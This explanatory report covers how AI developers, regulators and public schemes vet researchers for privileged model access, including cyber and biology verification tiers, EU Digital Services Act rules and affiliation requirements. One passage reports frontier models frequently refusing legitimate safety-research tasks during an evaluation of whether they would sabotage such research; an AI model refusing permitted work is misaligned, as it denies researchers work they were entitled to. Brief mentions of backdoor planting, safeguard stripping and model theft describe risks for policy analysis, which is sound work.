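# Vetting and credentialing researchers for privileged access to AI models

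## What privileged access is and who grants it

Privileged access means access to an AI model, or to related data, beyond what an ordinary paying user gets. A company that sells a chatbot to the public may let some researchers use a version that refuses fewer requests, test a model before its release, run experiments free of charge or study how customers use the product. The access-granting body is the developer, government agency, regulator or panel that chooses those researchers. Vetting means checking an applicant before granting access. Credentialing means giving the applicant a recognized status, such as "verified", that carries access rights.

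Choosing who gets access is hard because much AI research is dual-use, meaning its methods or results can serve both protection and attack. For example, a short program that triggers a software flaw can help an engineer confirm that a repair works, but it can also help an intruder break into any machine that hasn't been repaired. Both people may type the same request, so a body that grants access has to look at who is asking if it wants to serve the engineer and stop the intruder.

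### Four kinds of access

Developers safeguard their models by training them to refuse dangerous requests and by running separate filters, called classifiers, that block such requests as they arrive. A verification program relaxes these safeguards for applicants who pass a developer's checks. Under the October 2026 version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic lets approved security professionals use its models for tasks that the ordinary product may block, such as testing whether a flaw is exploitable. Extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data remain forbidden to everyone.

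Some researchers need access to a model before the public has it. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety and security researchers to apply for access to its next frontier models (the most capable of their time) so they could build tests for dangerous abilities or stage controlled demonstrations of harm. Applications closed in January 2025.

Other researchers need only money or computing power. OpenAI offers researchers up to $1,000 in credits for its API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model. The credits last 12 months and work only for publicly available models, so the only privilege is the lower cost.

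The deepest access goes beyond the product to a model's internals or to records of its use. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access to the model itself. With black-box access, a researcher sends requests and reads the answers, much as a customer does. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internals, such as log-probabilities, which indicate how probable the model rated each possible next piece of text. White-box access is full access, including the intermediate values the model computes and the ability to retrain it.

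Access to data works differently. For example, in a pilot Anthropic ran that spring, groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's model, without reading any of them (Anthropic, 2026). A researcher wrote a question, Claude answered it for every conversation, and the researcher saw only the resulting categories and their percentages.

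### Who grants access, and what each body protects

Developers make most of these decisions, since they hold the models. Misuse is their most public concern, but they also want to protect trade secrets and customers' privacy. Charnock and colleagues describe how an evaluator could use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture, or could carry know-how from one company to another. In the extreme case, a malicious evaluator could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to carry out a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues think leaks are unlikely, and point to protections that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, audit trails and on-site reading rooms.

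A developer also has a reputation to protect, which gives it a conflict of interest when deciding whether its critics get access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access. Without such a board, auditors who depend on the developer for access might expect to lose it after publishing unflattering results. Developers still decide who gets access, however. In June 2026, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defense and security think tank RUSI, found that standards for access were still fragmented and that AI companies were still setting them ad hoc.

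Government institutes that protect public safety and national security both receive privileged access and grant it. The two best known are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They depend largely on developers' goodwill for access. The British institute receives recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release under a voluntary arrangement, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. OpenAI also gave both institutes GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work, so that they could test its abilities and safeguards. The institutes decide which of their own researchers work on what they receive. Governments can also take part in a company's vetting. For example, Anthropic reviews every application for its highest cyber tier together with the US government.

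Public computing schemes allocate machine time paid for by taxpayers. The main one in the United States is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in 2024. These schemes aim to protect a scarce resource and distribute it fairly. The typical failure is a weak project using hours that a better one needed, so reviewers care more about scientific merit than criminal intent.

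Unlike all of these, regulators acting under a statute can require a company to give access. RUSI cites Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act, which let the European Commission's AI Office demand documents and evaluate general-purpose models, including through independent experts. Article 40 of the EU Digital Services Act goes further in opening access to outside researchers. A national regulator can grant someone the status of vetted researcher, and very large online platforms must then give that person access to non-public data. These laws protect the public's interest in scrutiny and the rights of the people whose data the researchers see. RUSI values the European approach mainly because its legal basis is published. It contrasts this with a US executive order of June 2026, under which companies would voluntarily let the government preview new models above a classified threshold.

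### Why ordinary access falls short

Researchers need privileged access when the public version of a model does not meet their needs, and the most obvious reason it may not is its safeguards. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares how the model handled the same request from an ordinary user and a vetted one. The request was for a working demonstration of a published software flaw, to check a repair. The model wrote and documented the demonstration for the vetted user but withheld it from the ordinary user, offering at most milder help, such as a tool to detect affected versions. OpenAI chose the example, so it shows that the barrier exists but provides little evidence of how often researchers encounter it.

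Biologists face the same barrier. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. In a thread on the company's forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, an anonymous poster working on diabetes reports that the system occasionally censors benign requests, and another poster writes that small university labs often cannot get the enterprise account they would need. Nobody can verify these accounts, though the first is consistent with OpenAI's statement.

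Safeguards can even hinder safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research when used as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, frequently refused to do the research tasks. When a model refuses a task, evaluators learn little about how it would have behaved while doing it, and early access to the model does not solve that problem.

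Other questions can't be answered by prompting alone, even if the model answers freely. Charnock and colleagues argue that the safeguards on a released product can lead an evaluator to conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability when the ability is only blocked. Limits on the number of requests can leave too few answers for a statistically sound result. Testing after release comes too late to inform the decision to release. Even evaluators with privileged access can have little time. The UK institute and Apollo Research, another evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

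Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, reviewed earlier studies and interviewed AI researchers. They found that lack of access to relevant models frequently limits research, but that the access required varies greatly between research areas. An economist may want only usage records, while someone studying how a model represents facts may want only access to its internals. A single "researcher" credential would give most holders kinds of access they do not need, each of which carries its own risk.

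### From GPT-2 to the verification programs

Selective access to language models dates fairly clearly to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). OpenAI withheld it for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes the two mechanisms it adopted instead. "Staged release" meant publishing larger and larger versions over several months, with time to study each. "Partnership-based sharing" meant giving the largest versions early to chosen partners in AI and security. Partners at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, and a survey by partners at Cornell found that readers rated the full model's text only marginally more credible than that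 of the next size down. In November OpenAI released the full model, reporting no strong evidence of misuse so far. It is unclear from this record whether the caution worked or the danger had been small to begin with, and OpenAI had acknowledged from the outset that others could rebuild the model.

For the next few years, researchers mostly had to apply for access and wait. OpenAI opened GPT-3 in 2020 as a private beta for approved customers and uses. Its academic program drew tens of thousands of applicants for what it called a very limited number of places. OpenAI (2021) dropped the waitlist in November 2021, crediting better safeguards. Meta (2022) offered its model OPT-175B for download and received more than 4,500 requests within about three months. By then it had admitted 668 entities, and others were still in the queue. Meta (2023) again promised case-by-case approval for a newer model,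 LLaMA, but within weeks someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, as CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported. By 2026 the leading American developers had moved to verification programs, in which they keep the model on their own servers and grant permissions to each person or organization using it.

The LLaMA leak explains part of that move. A developer cannot recall copies of a model once they are circulating. OpenAI had made this argument in 2020 when it chose to serve GPT-3 through an API, where it could cut off a user who proved harmful. The way a developer delivers access therefore affects how much harm a vetting mistake can do.

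### The two errors

Vetting can fail by granting access to someone who will misuse it (wrongful admission) or by refusing someone who would have used it properly (wrongful exclusion). Tightening a check usually reduces one error and increases the other. Meta, for instance, gave priority for OPT-175B to applicants with prior publications, a detailed research plan and an email address from a university or industry laboratory. The email criterion holds back impostors with free accounts, but also independent researchers, who have no post at any institution.

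Suppose 1,000 people apply for access and 10 of them intend harm. A light check stops 5 of the 10 and turns away 50 honest applicants. A heavier check stops 8 and turns away 200. The heavier check therefore prevents 3 more wrongful admissions but causes 150 more wrongful exclusions, so it is worthwhile only if a wrongful admission does at least 50 times as much damage as a wrongful exclusion. The difference is unlikely to be that large for a $1,000 grant of credits, but it may be even larger for a model that can break into a hospital's network.

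Advocates of strict screening and advocates of openness disagree largely about how the harm from wrongly admitting researchers compares with the harm from wrongly excluding them, which nobody has measured well. The best argument for strictness is that the damage from a wrongful admission may be sudden, public and irreversible. Wrongful exclusions rarely make news because nobody sees the flaws that would have been found or the papers that would have been written. Those who favor openness can fairly reply that screeners who hear only about wrongful admissions will keep tightening their criteria.

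Developers facing similar risks have differed in how widely they grant access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's April plan to widen access for verified defenders with Anthropic's decision to give Claude Mythos Preview, a model adept at finding and exploiting security flaws, to only about 40 organizations. By October, Anthropic had begun accepting applications from individuals, including independent researchers, for defensive work with later Mythos models.

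A better check can occasionally reduce both the number of unqualified applicants approved and the number of qualified applicants rejected. Anthropic asks applicants to link to evidence it can verify independently, such as a public registry, and warns that a screenshot is usually not enough. This makes forgery harder and takes little effort for qualified applicants who have a public record, but it doesn't help those who lack one.

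Whatever the form looks like, a screener has five basic questions to put to an applicant:

1. Who are you? Anthropic asks individuals for a government-issued photo ID and may ask for a live selfie.
2. Who vouches for you? OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* limits the credits to nonprofits and to researchers with an active affiliation to an academic or other research organization.
3. What will you do? OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires organizations to describe their proposed uses.
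4. Whose interests do you serve? An evaluator who works for several AI companies may know things that each would rather keep from the others.
5. Where are you from? In June 2026 a US export-control order told Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, its own employees included, from two of its models.

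## How verification programs sort applicants into tiers

A single standard for all applicants would be too strict for most or too lax for a few. An analyst who studies captured malware and a team that attacks live banking systems both need relaxed safeguards, but the team could do far more harm with them. Developers therefore divide access into tiers, each with its own permissions and entry requirements. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". This principle does not specify how much evidence each level of risk requires.

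### Matching screening to risk

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert rated the security risks of different kinds of model access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (RUSI, 2026), drawing on three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts. The rows of their Access–Risk Matrix are kinds of access, such as sending queries, reading a model's internals or altering them, and the columns are security risks, such as theft of the model. A high rating means the access is a primary route to the attack, which would be much harder without it. Medium means the access helps noticeably, and low means it helps only a little or indirectly.

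Hurel and colleagues rate sending queries as a medium risk for model theft, because a thief can train a copy on the answers, and for "weaponisation", the use of a model's abilities to do real-world harm. They rate permission to alter a model's internals as a high risk for weaponization, because whoever holds it can strip out safeguards or plant a backdoor. They conclude that this permission is the riskiest type of access and that sending queries is among the least risky. They call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Google, which develops frontier models, supported the project.

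The matrix concerns outside evaluators and only partly fits verification programs. Members of these programs mostly send queries, so they would all fall in the same row, even though querying a model that helps write attack code is riskier than querying one that refuses. Verification tiers differ mainly in how far the developer relaxes its safeguards, and the matrix has no row for that.

Hurel and colleagues find that stolen credentials, and access that stays open after it should have ended, make every kind of access more dangerous. They recommend hardware security keys and credentials that expire automatically. An honest researcher with a weak password can let in someone the screening kept out, so it makes sense to require security measures even from people who have passed every other check.

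### Anthropic's three cyber tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access until October 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) had announced plans in August to expand it. The program now has three tiers, which offer the same Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but differ in the work that the safeguards allow.

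Defense Access covers the daily work of a company's security staff: responding to break-ins, analyzing malware and confirming that reported flaws are real. Organizations and individuals can apply, and there is no default limit on the number of users.

Red Team Access also covers attacks carried out with the system owner's permission. A red team attacks systems to find their weaknesses before a real intruder does. Its members may want a model to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), build attack tools or imitate a known adversary. Only organizations can apply, for up to 75 users.

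Specialized Access is for authorized attacks on systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and the infrastructure that moves money between banks. It also covers research into the most severe techniques. The limit is 25 users. Running a power grid doesn't by itself qualify a company for Specialized Access, and Anthropic expects Defense Access to suit most operators of critical infrastructure.

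The evidence that Anthropic wants rises steeply between the first two tiers. For Defense Access, applicants verify an identity or a business, describe their security work and accept the terms. They don't have to prove any skill or reputation. For Red Team Access, the list depends on who is applying:

- A security testing firm needs one credential in its own name. It can be a recent credit in the CVE catalog, the public register of known software flaws, or the authority to assign CVE numbers. Full membership in FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, also counts, as does a testing accreditation such as CREST.
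- A smaller firm with none of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a recent redacted contract, test report or client reference.
- A company's in-house red team needs proof that the company runs a serious security program, such as a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty program at least 12 months old. It must also name the team and its lead, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Finally, it needs certified testers, public evidence of the team's work or a redacted internal report.
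- A government red team needs the same as an in-house team, minus the proof of a security program.

Matching a description on the list does not guarantee approval. For Specialized Access, an organization must also show that it has authority to test critical systems, and it must describe what it cannot do with Red Team Access.

Security requirements also rise with the tier. Organizations applying for Defense Access attest that they use multi-factor authentication, a login that needs more than a password, and replace their API keys at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, they must use phishing-resistant login and stop using long-lived keys. Red Team applicants attest that they run background checks, use company-controlled devices and limit outgoing network traffic. For Specialized Access, Anthropic also requires single sign-on and malware protection.

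Anthropic can check some requirements automatically. For example, its developer console keeps a workspace inactive until the API key settings meet the tier's rules, but it cannot verify that an employer ran a background check properly. Anthropic approves the organization, and an administrator there decides who gets access. In the two higher tiers, the administrator can add only members of the team named in the application.

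Anthropic also requires members, except for some exempt organizations, to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. The data can help Anthropic catch misusers whom the screening missed, but the requirement may deter honest firms whose contracts forbid them to leave a client's secrets with a third party. Anthropic plans to let eligible organizations keep the data in cloud storage that they control.

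### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on February 5, 2026, because restrictions aimed at intruders had also slowed down honest work (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). At first, researchers who wanted the most permissive models could only express interest in an invitation-only program.

By June, OpenAI was sorting customers' work into secure software development, defensive operations and authorized offensive testing. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reported that the present tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, date from August 10. Blue is for defensive tasks such as analyzing malware and checking repairs, while Red is for advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research.

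OpenAI varies the models between tiers as well as the tasks. Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general-purpose models. On the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, a Blue user has the same safeguards as the public. Daybreak Red relaxes them on those models too, and opens GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialized model that nobody outside the tier can use. GPT-6 Cyber needs yet another approval, so Daybreak in effect has a third level above Red.

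The two companies' programs differ mainly in what they let a freelancer use for defensive work. Anthropic's lowest tier gives a freelancer access to Mythos, its most capable class of model for security. OpenAI doesn't relax the safeguards on its newest models for a freelancer with Daybreak Blue, even for defense. Anthropic's approach is more generous, but it depends on safeguards that can distinguish defensive work from offensive work, and Anthropic warns that they still sometimes block work that a tier allows. OpenAI's approach relies less on that distinction but leaves individual defenders with older tools.

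Individuals applying for Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check. OpenAI also requires them to turn on a stricter login setting and register a physical security key. A digital key saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count, because the program requires a key that can't be copied to another device. Daybreak isn't available in every region.

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a different route for organizations. The organization fills in a form, and Persona, an identity-verification company, contacts it to complete a "Know Your Business" check. OpenAI then does its own eligibility and suitability checks and decides whether the organization gets Blue, Red or both. Red users must log in through their organization's single sign-on system. OpenAI also limits API requests for GPT-6 Cyber to approved internet addresses by default.

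OpenAI describes its criteria more loosely than Anthropic does. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Loose criteria leave room for judgment and give an impostor less to prepare for. They also make it harder for honest applicants to know whether they qualify. A firm with two certified testers can compare itself with Anthropic's criteria, but it cannot tell whether it would satisfy OpenAI.

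### The biology programs

Approval in one field does not extend to others. Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards in place for every member of the cyber program, so a security researcher with Specialized Access gets no extra help with virology.

Anthropic opened a separate Life Sciences Verification Program in September 2026. It makes standard grants to teams but requires a project-specific grant for high-risk work, and the grants have renewal periods. Project grants make sense in biology because a good laboratory can move from harmless to dangerous work without changing its staff or location, so a reviewer who approves the team would know little about its next experiment. Renewal lets the reviewer check again, but it adds paperwork for a laboratory whose work hasn't changed. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the model as the company's most capable for both cybersecurity and life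 sciences research, and as available to vetted organizations through the verification programs.

These grants are separate from Anthropic's financial support for scientists, such as the 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions announced in *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026).

OpenAI's special access program for the life sciences is open only to select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company, so those without one are excluded before any scientific or safety review. One complaint on OpenAI's forum is that small university laboratories often cannot get the enterprise account they would need. Eligible institutions request an application from their account representative, and OpenAI reviews their governance, biosafety and security controls, and intended use. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but OpenAI still blocks help with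 weapons.

OpenAI has another route for biologists who work on defense, the *Rosalind Biodefense Program*. It offers free use of GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, for projects such as disease surveillance and developing medical countermeasures. The program asks applicants with an existing application to explain how that application will make society more resilient. Applicants therefore have to show a benefit as well as a low risk of misuse.

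The table compares the cyber tiers with OpenAI's life-science program.

| Tier | Who may apply | Evidence | Security duties | What it permits | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Photo ID or business details; description of the work | For organizations, multi-factor login and weekly replacement of API keys, with stricter rules from December 15 | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Target of two days |
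| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users | Accreditation, CVE credit, certified testers or proof of a security program, depending on the applicant | Phishing-resistant login, company devices, network controls, background checks | Authorized attacks, exploits and attack tools | Target of two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems; account of what Red Team Access blocks | As for Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and malware protection | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure; the most severe techniques | No target |
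| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Adults, organizations and governments | Identity or business check; intended use | For individuals, a physical security key and stricter login | Defensive work, with relaxed safeguards on some models | No target |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organizations | Business check and a separate eligibility decision | Single sign-on; approved internet addresses for GPT-6 Cyber | Advanced testing, with relaxed safeguards on newer models and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber | No target |
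| OpenAI: life-science special access | Select institutions with a service agreement | Governance and safety indicators; intended use | Biosafety and security controls | More detailed answers on dual-use biology | No target |

### Three applicants to one program

Suppose a bug bounty hunter, a small testing firm and a power company's red team all apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

A bug bounty hunter looks for flaws in companies' products in return for advertised rewards. She applies as an individual from a paid account, shows her ID and describes her work. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. If it approves her, she can use Mythos to confirm that a flaw is real. She needs no further permission for bounty work she does independently and within each bounty program's rules.

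She may still have trouble if a company wants a full working exploit before it pays, because Anthropic lists exploit development under Red Team Access, which is closed to individuals. She could set up her own company, and a recent CVE credit in its name would match one of Anthropic's descriptions. But her company would also need an Enterprise or API account and would have to attest to all the security controls, including background checks.

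The testing firm has six employees and no accreditation, CVE credit or FIRST membership, so it uses the list for smaller firms. It meets every requirement on that list, with a three-year-old registration, a website, two certified testers and a redacted report from last spring. A rival founded eight months ago by two equally qualified testers would fail solely because its registration is too recent. The rule makes sense as a defense against shell companies that criminals set up to apply, but here it would exclude honest professionals until their firm had been registered for a year.

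Approval for Red Team Access would not yet let the firm do its main job of testing clients' networks, because by default it covers only work on the firm's own systems. To test a client's network, the firm must also register a managed service, which takes about a week on top of the two-week target for the tier. The firm's staff must run the model and review the results, and the client may not send prompts or see the model's raw output. Without this second approval, a vetted firm could pass its access on to unvetted clients. OpenAI is stricter. It excludes security services for outside customers from ordinary Daybreak access and directs firms that do such work to a separate partner program.

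All 20 members of the power company's red team do work that might justify Specialized Access. The company provides its listing in the official registry for its sector, shows that it is authorized to test the grid's control systems, and explains which tests Red Team Access would block. Anthropic then reviews the application with the US government and does not promise a decision date. If the team qualifies for Red Team Access, it can start with that tier while it waits.

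The rest of the company's security staff can use Defense Access, and employees who do no security work get no access. This limits the most dangerous permissions to a few people, but it also creates work for the administrators. For example, every administrator of the organization counts toward the limit of 25, and if the company exceeds that limit, all its workspaces in Anthropic's console lose the program's access until the count is back within it.

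### Track record as a credential

Red Team Access depends heavily on track record, meaning evidence that an applicant has already done legitimate security work. OpenAI also uses track record, at least in awarding credits. It said it wanted to give part of its $10 million in cybersecurity credits to teams with a "proven track record" of finding and repairing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. The first recipients included Trail of Bits and Calif, which employ specialists in vulnerability research.

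A track record is useful evidence because it takes time to build, so a criminal cannot easily produce one the week before applying. It also connects the applicant to people who can confirm what happened, such as staff at the company that received a bug report. Anyone whose record is public also has a reputation to lose. Anthropic wants the name on the evidence to match the name on the application. A LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough, presumably because its owner writes it.

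An applicant's record is better evidence of competence and past conduct than of present intentions. Someone skilled enough to find and report a serious flaw could also sell one. A certificate in offensive security is even weaker evidence of intentions, since it shows that the holder passed an exam in breaking into computers. These credentials are better at keeping out impostors and amateurs than at exposing a skilled insider who has decided to misuse the access. Anthropic does not rely on credentials alone, and their limits are an argument for its data retention and security rules.

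Relying on public evidence also favors people whose work is public. A tester may spend ten years on confidential contracts without giving a conference talk, and an employer may take credit for flaws an employee found. Newcomers need a record to get the tools that would help them build one. Students are also less able than companies such as banks to pay for certification exams.

Anthropic's list reduces this unfairness in two ways. It does not require a track record for Defense Access, the tier most honest applicants probably want. For Red Team Access, it accepts substitutes for publications: a small firm can offer a redacted report or a client reference, and an in-house team can offer an internal report. A person applying alone can get only Defense Access, even with dozens of CVE credits.

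## Affiliation requirements and independent researchers

Anthropic admits individuals to the lowest tier of its cyber program, but many other schemes require an institutional affiliation. An affiliation is a formal tie, usually a job, to a university, research institute or similar body. Organizations that grant access value it because it suggests that there is an institution to hold liable, that an ethics board has reviewed the research, that the work will be done somewhere secure and that the researcher has a career to lose. A university post is weaker evidence of most of these than it seems.

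### What a university post guarantees

A university can pay damages that a postdoc can't, but it has to pay only if it has signed an agreement or is legally responsible for its employee's actions. In academic programs, the developer often deals with the researcher alone. Under the August 2026 rules of Anthropic's AI for Science program, applicants are responsible for their own applications. Those with an employer promise that they have its consent, but the employer doesn't have to sign anything. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes a firmer arrangement in which some universities have an order form with OpenAI and manage the accounts themselves.

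Ethics boards exist mainly to protect the people and animals that researchers study. A project that asks a model to write attack code may involve neither, so the board may never see it. Affiliation is more useful when the experiment has human subjects, such as a test of whether a model can change voters' minds, because an independent researcher usually has no board to consult.

Secure facilities matter most in fields that need a physical laboratory, but much AI research happens on a laptop, which may be at the researcher's home. EU law requires applicants for platform data to describe their own security measures as well as prove their affiliation, so being at a university isn't enough to show that the data will be secure.

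The threat to a career is probably the best of the four reasons. A professor who misuses access can lose a post that took many years to get, and a university can discipline staff without proving a crime. The threat is weaker for a student who is about to leave. It also didn't stop Aleksandr Kogan, who held a post at Cambridge University when he collected the Facebook data that went to Cambridge Analytica.

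The threat of losing a job may even encourage misuse if the institution itself wants to misuse the data. Van de Kerkhof (2025), in *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access*, warns that governments could exploit data held by universities under political pressure, and gives Russia and Florida as examples. A researcher at such a university might risk their job by refusing to cooperate.

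Affiliation is more useful for detecting impostors, because a university that confirms someone's employment has at least met the person. To prevent fraud, OpenAI checks that both the applicant and the institution are legitimate before it awards research credits.

### The EU's legal test

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act includes an affiliation requirement for vetted researchers. The article applies to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. It contains the most detailed legal definition of a legitimate researcher in this field, although it doesn't cover AI models in general. A regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator decides who qualifies. Ireland's coordinator handles many of the requests because most of the largest social media companies have their European base there.

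Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA*, a guide from that Irish regulator, sets out the seven conditions in Article 40(8). Applicants must show that:

1. they are affiliated with a research organization;
2. they are independent of commercial interests;
3. they have disclosed who funds the research;
4. they can meet the security, confidentiality and data-protection requirements that suit the data, and have described how;
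5. the data and the period of access are necessary for the research and proportionate to it;
6. the research will help people understand systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections, or assess what platforms do to reduce them;
7. they will publish the results free of charge within a reasonable time.

Every member of a team must meet all seven requirements. Vetted status covers only the project in the application, so a researcher who wants to use the same data for another study has to apply again.

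The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) suggests what evidence regulators should accept. Researchers can prove affiliation with an employment contract or "any other form of legal association" with the organization. A declaration may be enough to show commercial independence, so regulators may rely on the applicant's word for that condition.

Article 40 takes its definition of "research organisation" from *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019), a copyright law. The term covers universities, research institutes and any other entity whose primary goal is scientific research, or education that includes such research. The organization must also operate on a non-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in its research, or pursue a public-interest mission that a member state recognizes. No company with decisive influence over the organization may get preferential access to its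 results.

That definition was meant to settle who may copy protected works in order to analyze them by computer. It covers an organization's purpose and who benefits from it, so an institute with careless security and no ethics board can still meet it. The other conditions in Article 40(8) have to make up for this.

The definition also covers more than universities. Quintais (2025), in *What Is a 'Research Organisation' and Why It Matters*, notes that hospitals can qualify if they do research. He also discusses a German copyright case about LAION, a nonprofit that builds open datasets for training AI. The Hamburg Regional Court treated LAION as a research organization even though companies trained commercial models on its data and some of its members did paid work for such companies. If regulators read Article 40 the same way, independent researchers could qualify by founding a research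 nonprofit. This is uncertain, though. Quintais finds that different countries could interpret the definition differently and thinks the EU's highest court may have to settle it.

A person with no legal tie to a research organization falls outside the definition, regardless of skill. Most corporate research staff and most journalists also fall outside it, while civil-society groups can qualify if they conduct scientific research. A postdoc between contracts can't apply without another formal tie to an institution. All of them can still ask platforms for publicly accessible data under Article 40(12), if they meet its conditions.

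Van de Kerkhof points out that the law allows a university anywhere in the world to qualify, and doubts that regulators have adequate means to refuse one with dubious allegiances. An EU citizen with a long record of good independent work could therefore fail an affiliation requirement that an employee of a state-controlled university would meet.

### Academic programs at Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers set their own rules for the subscriptions and credits that they give to researchers.

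| Program | What it offers | Who may apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Team plan for scientists | 1 to 25 seats for a year, free or $15 a month each | Principal investigators at accredited universities and nonprofit research institutes |
| Anthropic: AI for Science | Up to $50,000 in credits per project | Any researcher |
| Anthropic: External Researcher Access Program | Credits for AI safety and alignment research | Researchers in those fields; the 2024 form asked for an institution |
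| OpenAI: Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 in credits | Researchers with an active affiliation, and nonprofits that do research |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Three seats for up to a year | University faculty and postdocs who have published in the past three years |

These programs mostly subsidize models that anyone in a supported country can buy, so the main reasons for an affiliation rule are to ration the subsidy and prevent fraud.

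OpenAI rations its free ChatGPT seats for academic researchers because demand is high. In July 2026, it opened the program to degree-granting institutions "with a high level of research activity" (*Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*). This requirement excluded many teaching colleges as well as independent researchers. By August, OpenAI had more than 13,000 applications for up to 65,000 seats, according to the University of Oklahoma's memo to staff, *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). OpenAI planned to allocate the first 10,000 seats by lottery among eligible applicants. The verification company SheerID checked affiliations, and applicants had to supply a recent paper from one of three preprint servers. Students could join only if a researcher invited them.

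Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* requires a principal investigator, the scientist who leads a laboratory or project, to apply. Anthropic confirms the investigator's affiliation and then lets them add students and other researchers. The plan excludes for-profit companies and contract research organizations. Relying on the investigator to vet everyone else saves Anthropic work, but it makes a student's access depend on their supervisor's interest in AI. Anthropic can close the account if the investigator adds ineligible people to get more cheap seats.

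Anthropic has opened its larger grants to researchers without an institutional affiliation. In July 2026, it still described AI for Science as a program for researchers affiliated with research institutions, with up to $20,000 in credits. In August it raised the limit to $50,000 and announced that "[a]ny researcher is eligible to apply", and the rules from that month contain no affiliation condition. Independent researchers may still lose to applicants with laboratories and long publication lists, since Anthropic awards the credits to the highest-scoring projects and the old criteria explicitly counted a team's credentials.

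In 2024, Anthropic asked applicants to its External Researcher Access Program for their institution and role, a GitHub profile, a short research plan and links to relevant work. An independent researcher would have had to leave the institution field blank or explain the lack of affiliation, but could still show their work. The program gives no access to nonpublic models.

In the call for applications to its Researcher Access Program, OpenAI says it is especially interested in researchers with limited financial and institutional resources, but its eligibility rules require an active affiliation. A researcher at a poor university can satisfy both, but someone with no institution can't apply as an individual. OpenAI also ties the credits to the institution named in the application, so a researcher who moves to another university has to apply again, even if the project hasn't changed.

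### The authorization gap

Belonging to an institution can also delay a researcher. After a developer awards access, the scientist's university may still have to decide whether the scientist can use it. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) calls the distance between the award and authorized research use the "authorization gap".

Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, examined 15 publicly documented routes to AI models or computing power as they stood on September 19, 2026. Ten met the study's criteria, which required a route to offer frontier models or computing for AI, name academic or nonprofit researchers as its audience, publish its terms, and accept applications or plan to. AI developers ran six of the ten, universities or a consortium ran three, and a public agency ran one. Of the other five, three had passed their deadlines and two offered general cloud credits without mentioning AI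 on the relevant pages.

Lavinda then had the terms coded in two separate passes with the help of AI models. Both passes found that five programs had a hard filter on the type of institution and five had none. Lavinda had selected programs that named academics or nonprofit researchers, so this doesn't mean half the programs welcome independent researchers. The sample is also small and mostly American.

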